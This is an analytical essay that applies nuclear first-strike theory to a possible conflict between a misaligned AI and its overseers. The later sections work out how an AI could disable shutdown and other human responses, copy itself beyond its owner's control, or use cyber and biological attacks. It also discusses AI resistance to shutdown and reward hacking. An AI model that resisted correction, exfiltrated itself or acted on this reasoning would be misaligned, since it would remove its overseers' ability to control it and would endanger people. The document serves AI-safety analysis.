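# First-strike advantage and preemption: what nuclear strategy implies about conflict between AI and humanity

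## What a first strike means in nuclear strategy and for AI

In Cold War nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack that one side launches before the other has attacked, to gain from going first. American analysts in the 1950s studied how the United States and the Soviet Union might end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. They found that the risk depended largely on how many of each side's weapons would survive if the other side fired first. Philosophers and lawyers have since applied similar reasoning to a conflict between people and an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from theirs. Because people can switch such a system off, an AI that foresees this may do better to act first, and people who foresee that may do better to switch it off sooner.

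### Deterrence and the second strike

To deter an attack is to convince the attacker that it would lose too much for the attack to be worth starting. With nuclear weapons, the expected loss comes mostly from retaliation, because planners could not count on any defence to stop the bombs. In the first year after Hiroshima, many people concluded that the atomic bomb was an attacker's weapon, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer held that surprise and terror were intrinsic to it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A country that destroys its enemy's cities gains little if it loses its own a few hours or days later. A good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, or even the attacker's belief that there is a good chance. Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces, which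 had been to win wars, would from now on be to avert them.

All this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. In the early 1950s American retaliation depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, which stood unsheltered on fairly few airfields, some overseas and close to Soviet territory. The RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, began studying the problem in 1951. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) assessed each way of basing the bombers by how many the United States would probably lose on the ground, as well as by fuel, supply and distance to target.

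Two years later RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) drew the general lesson that protecting a force is a different problem from enlarging it. RAND had examined American forces that outmatched the Soviet ones in numbers and quality before an attack, and found that what survived was nearly powerless. One atom bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy a great many modern jets. A large unprotected force might even invite attack, since Soviet planners would see that they could win only by striking first. RAND estimated that a remedy (more warning, shelters, faster take-off, spare airfields) would cost about 5 per cent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on the bombers and their defence.

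The best-known statement of the argument is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) by Albert Wohlstetter, who led these studies. It argued that, contrary to common belief, two countries with hydrogen bombs do not automatically deter each other. A journalist had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would almost certainly never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points under very strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving so large an attack at around one in a million.

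On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate severely after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. A force that fails at any one of these fails altogether, and a system that does well at one may do badly at the next. Submarines are hard to find, for instance, but in 1958 they were also hard to reach with an order. Some weapons could do harm because they were good only for attack. Wohlstetter warned that missiles stationed near the Soviet border, too exposed to survive a Soviet strike but well placed to deliver one, would look like preparation for a surprise attack and might provoke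 a war.

Strategists came to call a balance "stable" when both sides had forces that could survive a first strike. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this use of the word to the economist Thomas Schelling, who borrowed it from models of the national economy in early 1958, apparently before he knew much about RAND's work on protecting bombers. By the end of that year, Schelling was defining a stable balance as one in which neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back, whether or not their forces are equal in number.

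### Disarming, going first and having a reason to attack

People arguing about first strikes often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a side can disarm its opponent, whether it gains by striking first, and whether it has reason to attack at all.

Strategists calculated whether a side could disarm its opponent based on targets, weapons and warning. A side that can do so may still choose not to. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and could have used them without fear of nuclear retaliation. Brodie observed that it was relying on its reputation for benignity and its evident weariness of war to reassure other powers.

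The first-strike advantage is the difference between how a side would fare if it struck first and how it would fare if its enemy did. Suppose a country would lose ten cities in a war it started and fifty in a war its enemy started. Its first-strike advantage is forty cities. That is very large, even though striking first would not come close to disarming the enemy and the country would lose no cities if both sides kept the peace.

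Whether a state has reason to attack therefore also depends on how attacking compares with its best alternative. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". A Soviet government secure at home would have every reason to leave the United States alone. But it might judge a surprise attack the smaller risk, even if it expected heavy losses, if it faced disastrous defeat in a regional war or a revolt spreading through its satellites, or believed an American attack was coming. Governments also sometimes attack at poor odds. RAND recalled that in 1941 Japanese planners debated whether the attack on Pearl Harbor had a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of success, inclined to the lower figure, and went ahead. A few days before the attack, an American staff conference had judged the hazards too great for Japan to go to war.

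The three answers can also coincide. Wohlstetter imagined that each superpower could destroy the other's society and retaliatory forces by striking first. He compared this to a Western gun duel, in which a man escapes unharmed if he shoots first but has hardly any hope if he waits. Much of the later theory is about how close a real conflict comes to that case.

Offence dominance is easily confused with first-strike advantage. A domain is offence-dominant when attacking costs much less than defending. Wohlstetter's example was a squadron of heavy bombers that cost about half a billion dollars over five years, including its tankers and equipment. A single missile costing some sixteen million might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better. At that ratio, the defender could not win by building more airfields.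 Cheap attack makes a first strike more tempting when the targets are the enemy's weapons. If those weapons are safe and only cities are exposed, an equally cheap attack can still bring a ruinous reply.

### Misaligned AI and its overseers

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users do not want. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, trace the problem to how developers train these systems. Developers reward behaviour rather than writing a goal into the program, and the system ends up with whatever tendencies the rewards strengthened. In one well-known case, developers trained an AI to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting objects along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same objects repeatedly, and never finished the race. An AI can also learn the wrong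 goal from a correct reward. One that learned to gather apples and shields in a game full of monsters kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, when shields had no use.

Mistakes like these harm nobody, but they would matter much more in a system that could make and carry out long plans. This is because such a system could reach almost any goal more easily if it kept running, kept its present goal and acquired resources. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. It is the main theoretical reason to expect that a capable misaligned AI would resist correction, whatever its goal.

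The overseers are the people and institutions able to monitor, retrain, replace or shut down an AI, starting with the company that owns it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI is property under present law, so its owner may copy, constrain, modify or delete it at will. They expect governments to take the owner's side if the AI resists. The owner also has a commercial motive to act, even if it does not fear a catastrophe, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.

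Conflicting goals alone do not give either side a reason to fight. Goldstein shows this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* with a standard model of war. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over them, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both than war. Such bargains fail when the sides disagree about who would win, or when one cannot trust the other to keep its word. Goldstein thinks both failures are especially likely between people and AIs. For example, by agreeing to let people install an off-switch, an AI would give up some of its power and become less able to hold them to the rest of the deal.

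### What counts as a strike

On the AI's side, a strike is an attempt to end human control by permanently removing people's ability to shut the system down, retrain it or replace it. It might involve violence, such as an attack on power grids or the release of a pathogen, or consist mainly of seizing computers and locking people out of them. Lying in a safety test or refusing a task falls short of a strike. Self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies itself to computers its owner does not control, is harder to classify. It resembles moving bombers to a sheltered airfield, since it helps the AI survive without disarming anyone, but overseers who discovered it would have good reason to treat it as preparation for a strike.

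A strike by humans means shutting down, retraining or replacing the AI. The term describes the effect on the AI's goals and implies no wrongdoing. An AI that has been switched off achieves nothing further, and retraining can be just as final because the system then pursues a different goal. Salib and Goldstein add that forcing a misaligned AI to work for human purposes would frustrate its goals nearly as reliably as turning it off. An AI with no copies beyond its owner's reach also can't launch a second strike.

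Neither side has to be a state, or even a single decision-maker. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, and that the AI side could be one powerful agent, a swarm of identical copies or a loose alliance of different systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies which share a goal and can coordinate are best described as one actor. Humanity is harder to treat as one actor, but a company, its government and the courts would probably pursue the same goal once an AI openly resisted shutdown.

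One question is whether a misaligned AI that is ahead of people in some domain, such as cyber operations, would face pressure to use that advantage before they shut it down or replace it. The other is whether people who suspect an AI of planning this would face pressure to act first, on evidence they would otherwise consider too weak.

### How strong the AI would have to be

Both questions depend on the AI's strength. Salib and Goldstein sort AIs into three classes. A low-power system is one that people can reliably control, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein give the example of GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Moderate-power systems cover a wide range between these two. They are roughly as capable as people and have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but would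 run a real risk in trying. Strategic reasoning is useful for analyzing conflict with these moderate-power systems. It is not useful when one side is far stronger, and Goldstein remarks that models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills.

The upper limit is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2014, and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective counter to every move the opponents could make. Several recent works examine whether a state could gain such a lead by building advanced AI before its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets the threshold at undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly, which is Wohlstetter's problem from the attacker's side.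 *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" of that kind from a lesser "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that AI may improve too continuously for any single advance to confer dominance, and that military strength may still depend largely on how many drones and other weapons a country has.

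An AI that held a decisive strategic advantage, and expected to keep it, would have no need to hurry, since nothing people did could stop it later. An AI without one could still do enormous damage, even in an attack that also destroyed the AI. Any pressure to strike first would fall on AIs of moderate power, which might win or lose, and on the people deciding how to deal with them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report's view that people could lose control of AI systems able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and its caution that experts differ widely on how likely this is.

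## Counterforce and the disarming first strike

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Only counterforce can disarm an opponent, because a country that has lost its cities but kept its missiles can still retaliate.

Cities are easier to destroy than nuclear forces. A city is large, fixed and unarmoured, so a nuclear missile that lands a kilometre off will still destroy much of it. A missile in a silo sits in a reinforced shaft that withstands all but a very close explosion, and an attacker has to find a submarine before aiming at it. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that "inhumane" weapons, which can devastate cities but cannot reach the enemy's forces, may be the safer kind to own because they give neither side a reason to strike first. He compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages,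 and knew that his conclusion would trouble supporters of disarmament.

American policy shifted between these aims. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first favoured counterforce, but in December 1963 he switched to "Assured Destruction", a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the attacker's society. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, he had come to think that the horror of an all-out exchange was the best safeguard against one. He also saw that the armed services could use counterforce to justify ever larger budgets. In *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, Builder (1978) argued that counterforce weapons would deter conflict rather than make war more likely, and that the United States needed a credible first-use option more than the Soviet Union did.

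Leitenberg (2026) points out that a country's counterforce capability varies with how its force interacts with its opponent's, including whether its force has already suffered a strike and whether the missiles it is targeting have already left their silos.

### What counted as a "splendid" strike

Strategists usually credit the phrase "splendid first strike" to Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND. In the strict sense, such a strike destroys every weapon the opponent could use to retaliate. Kahn and his colleagues also considered a looser standard, under which some weapons survive but the attacker can bear the damage they do.

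Strategists disagreed about how much damage a government would bear. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) criticized the popular theory of "minimum deterrence", which held that a small force able to kill some ten million Russians would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. Ten million was about a twentieth of the Soviet population, and the country had recovered from losing more than twice as many people in the Second World War. Deterrence also depended on comparing risks, so ten million deaths might look bearable to leaders who expected an American attack to kill perhaps 150 million. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that the United States had to promise, with high confidence, many times ten million deaths and an economic setback lasting at least a generation. By that standard, a Soviet strike could have succeeded even if it left many American weapons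 intact.

Under the strict standard, the attacker needs to know the chance that no weapons survive. Under the looser one, it needs to know how many are likely to survive and how many of those would reach their targets.

### The arithmetic

Kahn defended such calculations against people who distrusted them. A Hudson Institute paper on his work quotes his reply that analyses without numbers can mislead just as badly, and that numbers are the only accurate way to communicate even an intuition.

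Suppose the opponent has N missiles, each in its own silo, and the attacker aims k warheads at each silo. Each warhead has a probability p of destroying its silo, independently of the others. A silo survives one warhead with probability 1 − p and all k with probability (1 − p)^k, so on average N(1 − p)^k missiles survive. The probability that a given silo is destroyed is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the probability that all N are destroyed is [1 − (1 − p)^k]^N.

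With 200 silos and warheads that work nine times in ten, the results are:

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Expected surviving missiles | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 2 | 400 | 2 | about 13% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | about 82% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.02 | about 98% |

Two warheads per silo destroy 99 per cent of the opponent's missiles on average, but the attack will probably fail by the strict standard of destroying every missile. With this many targets, a small chance of missing each one adds up to a large chance of missing at least one.

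The formulas assume independent failures, but many real failures share a cause, such as a flaw in a fuze design or a warning that lets the opponent launch in time. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that ruins the whole attack. With three warheads per silo, the chance of complete success falls only from 82 to 78 per cent. But the expected number of survivors rises from 0.2 to about 10, because all 200 missiles survive if the fault occurs. An attacker who looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the added danger. Adding warheads would not remove that danger, since the same fault would disable them too.

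Extra warheads also do nothing if they are aimed at the wrong location. Suppose the targets are mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of locating each one. Three warheads per launcher now leave an average of 2.2 survivors, and the chance of destroying every launcher drops to 11 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of warheads would raise that chance only to 13 per cent. If the attacker knows that it hasn't located one of the launchers, it has no chance of destroying them all.

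### How defenders spoil the calculation

Each way of protecting a force changes a different term in the calculation. Hardening lowers p, the chance that a warhead destroys its target. If stronger silos cut p from 0.9 to 0.5, an attack with two warheads per silo leaves 50 of the 200 missiles intact instead of 2. Dispersal raises N, the number of targets. An attacker that sends two warheads against each of 20 airfields has an 82 per cent chance of destroying all of them and every bomber parked there. If the defender spreads the same bombers over 200 airfields, the attacker needs ten times as many warheads and its chance of destroying them all falls to 13 per cent.

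Mobile launchers and submarines are hard to defeat with more warheads because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted the United States to use all of these methods. They recommended scattering its B-47 bombers in an emergency and building hardened missiles faster. RAND was also studying missiles on barges and a missile-launching aircraft that could stay airborne for three to five days. Wohlstetter and Rowen put even more weight on protecting commanders and their communications, which had to keep working for days under attack.

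Attackers gained an advantage of their own in the 1970s, when the superpowers began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. If two countries have 200 silo-based missiles each, and every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force will leave 20 enemy missiles intact and have none left itself. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each enemy silo by firing only 40 missiles. It will destroy about 198 missiles and the 1,980 warheads on them, and keep 160 missiles in reserve. The opponent could do the same by firing first, so these missiles also create pressure to fire early.

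### Accuracy and the return of the disarming strike

By the mid-1960s each superpower had so many weapons, on so many kinds of launcher, that neither could hope to disarm the other. This condition became known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that it was ending. Russia's force had shrunk and decayed while American weapons had become more accurate, and their model of a surprise attack suggested that the United States could destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. They modeled an attack on Russia because its arsenal was the hardest to destroy, although they thought the American improvements were aimed mainly at China.

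The model assigned 2,890 American weapons to 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target. It assumed that the attack came in peacetime, with Russian submarines in port, bombers gathered at a few bases and mobile missiles in their garrisons. It also assumed that the United States had secretly brought its force to full readiness and that Russia could not launch its missiles before the first warheads arrived.

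These assumptions drew most of the criticism. Podvig (2006), in *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, replied that very little is known about how often Russia's mobile missiles leave their garrisons. Some evidence suggested that up to a quarter might be in the field in peacetime. He thought the gap in Russia's radar cover was smaller than it looked, and that missiles fired through it from the Pacific could not reach every target. Above all, he doubted that an attack would come without a crisis, during which Russia would have time to disperse its forces. Lieber and Press answered that a few experts had told them of periods when no mobile missiles were on patrol, and that stealth bombers could cover targets the Pacific submarines could not. But they agreed that a strike without a prior crisis was very unlikely and that an alerted Russian force would be much harder to destroy. They had therefore shown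 only that Russia's ordinary peacetime posture was vulnerable, provided it was as relaxed as they believed.

In Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' exchange of letters, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), the political scientist James Wirtz argued that the opportunity and the motive for a disarming strike would rarely coincide. In quiet times a strike might be technically possible, but nobody would have reason to risk one. In a crisis leaders might be tempted, but both sides would already have put their forces on alert. He also noted that the model would have shown Russian supremacy if it had made the same favourable assumptions about Russia.

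Wirtz also asked what the United States would gain. An attack on this scale might kill or injure around 25 million people in Russia. It would use up nearly the whole American strategic arsenal, perhaps leaving the United States with fewer weapons than Britain, France or China. If even 100 one-megaton warheads survived and struck American cities, they could kill between 25 and 66 million people. Tom Sauer, another critic, thought a single accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter. By that standard, which is far stricter than Wohlstetter and Rowen's, the attacker needs the last column of the table to be very close to 100 per cent.

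Lieber and Press returned to the subject in 2017, and the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarizes their findings. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. By the formula above, reducing the expected number of survivors among 200 silos to 2 would take 9,800 of the 1985 warheads, or 49 per silo, but only 400 of the 2017 warheads, or 2 per silo.

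They credit better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position. Postol (2017) describes another cause, a new fuze that detonates a warhead above the silo if the warhead would otherwise overshoot. The fuze raises the chance of destroying the silo without making the missile more accurate.

*Article Review 88* (Ludvik 2017) describes other ways accuracy helps an attacker. Planners used to worry about "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion wrecks the next warhead on its way to the same target. An inaccurate warhead could miss the silo and also spoil the follow-up shot. If warheads no longer miss, a silo survives only when its warhead fails in flight, and then there is no explosion to wreck the second warhead. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to produce little fallout. Such an attack would kill far fewer civilians, which might make leaders more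 willing to order it.

Ludvik accepts these trends but finds the argument weaker for mobile weapons. Lieber and Press showed how thoroughly modern sensors could watch North Korea's roads, but conceded in a footnote that the result did not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China. For submarines, secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War evidence. Ludvik adds that stronger states have often considered disarming a small nuclear power but have never done it. Lieber and Press themselves wrote in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation.

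### Whether AI can find hidden weapons

If an attacker can reliably hit whatever it can locate, a nuclear force survives mostly by hiding. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could end that protection. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they said they think AI will help the searching side, but probably not enough to make a disarming strike on a major power attractive.

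Submarines are the hardest targets for a disarming first strike. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says that even then the Navy could not have carried out a splendid first strike.

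Recent studies of submarines mostly support this view. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real but gradual improvement in detection. It expects no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that a country can use the same new sensors and underwater drones to guard its submarines against pursuers. The older *Transparent Oceans?* (ANU National Security College, 2020) is more pessimistic, warning in its subtitle that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable".

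The South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese study from August 2025 that makes a more dramatic claim. The researchers said an AI system that directs a submarine hunt could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. Even if the system performed that well in war, it would not be enough for a disarming strike. If ten submarines were at sea, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one got away, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

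Mobile launchers look more exposed. Intelligence agencies already hold more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and AI is good at sorting through such material. Even if it only narrows the area where a launcher might be, the attacker can blanket that area with fewer warheads. But Lalwani points out that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and moving under cloud. Winter-Levy adds that launchers could drive faster. None of these measures requires the defender to match the attacker's AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's suggestion that AI may even improve deception enough to make hidden forces safer.

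An attacker could also try to stop the surviving weapons from being launched or reaching their targets. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most likely way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. Such an attack might delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for launchers. Yet British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the commander judges that Britain has been destroyed. Missile defence is less likely to work, because a decoy usually costs less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

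People who expect AI to upset deterrence generally think it will do so by speeding up weapons research. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how several advances might work together: sensors that find submarines and launchers, missiles precise enough to kill few civilians, and defences that intercept any surviving missiles. None of these would have to be perfect if they were used together.

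The disagreement is largely about whether the defender would have time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on it having that chance, and Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change their conclusion. Submarines take years to redesign, though a country can hang netting or send more boats to sea much sooner. Even with a sudden lead, the attacker would be unsure of its own estimates, because it could not rehearse destroying every enemy submarine, or test malware on the enemy's real command network without risking discovery. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a report that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

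## Whether an AI with an edge in one domain could disarm humanity

To disarm humanity, an AI would have to end people's ability to shut it down, retake the computers it runs on and retaliate, and it would have to finish before they responded. It would not have to kill anyone. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so containment alone would meet that standard.

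A narrow edge would be enough for such a strike if four premises held:

1. The domain favours attack.
2. The AI leads in that domain, even over defenders who use AI themselves.
3. Success in that domain removes every route by which people could respond.
4. The AI survives its own attack and keeps what it needs to go on running.

The first two conditions can partly make up for each other. A large enough lead might overcome a domain that favours the defender, and a small lead might be enough where attack is very easy. Nothing can make up for failing the third condition, because one working response could undo everything else. The fourth matters to any AI that has to keep operating to reach its goal.

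### Five ways of responding

Suppose people have five ways to respond to an AI that has begun to attack. Its developer can send a shutdown command, the data centre's staff can cut the power, the grid operator can disconnect the building, the police can seize it and the armed forces can destroy it. If the AI has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each response, its chance of disabling all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. As in the silo calculation, the chance of disabling every target is much lower than the chance of disabling any one of them. On average only half a response survives, but about two attempts in five fail because at least one response survives. To succeed nine times in ten, the AI would need about a 98 per cent chance against each response.

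| Human responses | Chance that the AI disables all of them |
|---|---|
| Five, all independent | 59% |
| Ten, all independent | 35% |
| Five, with one weakness shared by three of them | 73% |
| Five, with one weakness shared by all of them | 90% |
| Five, one of which the AI has only a 1% chance of disabling | 0.7% |

Responses that depend on the same thing share a weakness. If the developer, the grid operator and the police can act only on messages sent over one network, an AI can stop all three by breaking that network. Adding a fourth response that uses the same network would not help. But a single response that the AI can hardly disrupt brings its chance of disarming humanity close to zero, however weak the others are. Overseers who can add only one more safeguard should therefore choose one that works differently from those they have.

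The table also assumes that a disabled response stays disabled, but people can repair it. If each of the five responses has a 5 per cent chance of coming back before the AI has finished, the chance of complete success falls from 59 to 46 per cent. A slow attack gives people more time for repairs, unless they don't know what they are fighting. In a crisis exercise run by RAND, players advising the US president learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind a cyberattack. Officials who blame a foreign government have no reason to cut power to a data centre at home.

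### Cyber operations

Of the domains in which an AI might lead, cyber operations are closest to the controls that overseers use. A case in October 2026 tested how defenders cope when AI finds a serious weakness. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, had two flaws, both more than a decade old, that allowed an attacker to run commands on other people's servers. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed the bugs in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to help work out how to exploit them, and told the foundation that maintains the language. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that PHP's small group of maintainers had known of the problem.

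The foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell*. But Arghire (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out. Website operators around the world then rushed to install the fixes, as Kerner (2026) describes in *PHP2Shell explained*. Accounts of the damage differ. Ferreira's headline described the exploit as ravaging servers, while Whittaker wrote that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

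The case partly supports the first premise. One weakness, from a list of old bugs that people had judged harmless, left most of the web open to attack. Other software projects presumably have such lists too. But shared software is also easier to repair, because one fix works for every site that installs it.

This case is weaker evidence about a hostile AI, because the finders wanted the flaws fixed. Months passed between their discovery and the release of the fixes. A misaligned AI that found the same flaws could have kept quiet and had at least that long to prepare. Defenders would have learned of the flaws only from the attack, or when someone else found them.

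How likely someone else is to find the same vulnerabilities depends on the AI's lead. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes how one organization might stay ahead by restricting access to its best models or training them on data and tools that nobody else has. A government with classified material could lead in offensive hacking without leading in AI generally. The paper also notes that a faster but less capable model can beat a smarter one when speed matters most, as it often does in patching.

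Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI alignment, points out that somewhat weaker AIs would already be at work when the first superintelligent AI arrived. Some of them would be in the same company, strengthening its security and helping to watch the new system. A lead over unaided people would help the new system little against such defenders. Carlsmith nevertheless finds it disturbingly plausible that a very fast jump in capability would give the first superintelligent system a decisive strategic advantage. The weaker AIs would also fail as a check if they joined the attack, or if each of them simply stopped working for people.

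A purely digital attack has the most trouble with the third premise. PHP runs websites, and a technician can cut the power without one. Hacking can't operate a switch that has no network connection. The AI would have to deceive or pay the person beside it, or copy itself to other computers beforehand so that the switch no longer mattered. Copying might need only hacking, whereas deceiving people takes a different skill. Copying is therefore the strongest reason to think that a lead in cyber operations could do much to disarm humanity, since people would have to find the copies before they could turn them off.

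Attacking communications and power would slow the human response, but the AI's copies also need electricity and networks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether cyberattacks would be enough to give a government using AI a decisive strategic advantage over other states. Such a government would have soldiers and engineers to follow up a successful cyberattack, whereas a misaligned AI would first have to recruit or replace such people.

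### Biology and RAND's study of extinction

Biology is the other hard case because a pathogen can spread without further help from whoever released it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that progress in do-it-yourself biology might let anyone with basic training kill millions. Killing millions would not disarm humanity, but a RAND team has examined how much further an AI could go.

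*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer and colleagues, 2025) began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, since a few thousand survivors might eventually rebuild the population. Michael Vermeer described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

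They worked through three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few weapons to target everyone or to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks that a combination of engineered diseases could probably do worse, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not tell whether extinction was likely in this scenario and could not rule it out.
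- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Mass production of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though the team was unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

The researchers also found that, in every scenario, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these four would fail. Great skill in biology would give an AI, at most, part of the control it needs over physical systems.

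*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Dutch organization Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND was wrong to set the threshold at killing everyone, because conquerors seldom do so. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. The reply adds that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

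The objection is right that an AI could disarm humanity without killing nearly everyone. The 800,000 survivors in RAND's arithmetic matter a great deal to the future of the species, but people scattered across islands and mountain villages could not shut down a data centre. An AI could leave far more people alive than that and still achieve its goal. The Dutch example is less helpful for understanding how an AI would do this. The German army was already in the Netherlands when the bombs fell and could occupy the country afterwards, and the Dutch had no equivalent of shutting down an AI.

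Lowering the bar does little for an AI whose only advantage is in biology. Disease takes time to spread, and anyone still well enough could switch off the AI's power, so the AI would have to avoid suspicion throughout. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story in which an AI causes a plague that lasts for years without anyone suspecting the AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this hard to believe even in today's world, let alone in one used to such powerful systems.

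The third and fourth premises are also in tension here. An epidemic that kills more people leaves fewer to respond, but also fewer to run power stations and replace broken machines. The Sociable quotes RAND's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Capable robots, or human helpers whom the AI kept alive, would ease this problem. Without either, an AI would gain more from threatening to release a pathogen than from releasing it. The threat might deter people from shutting the AI down, but they would still be able to do it.
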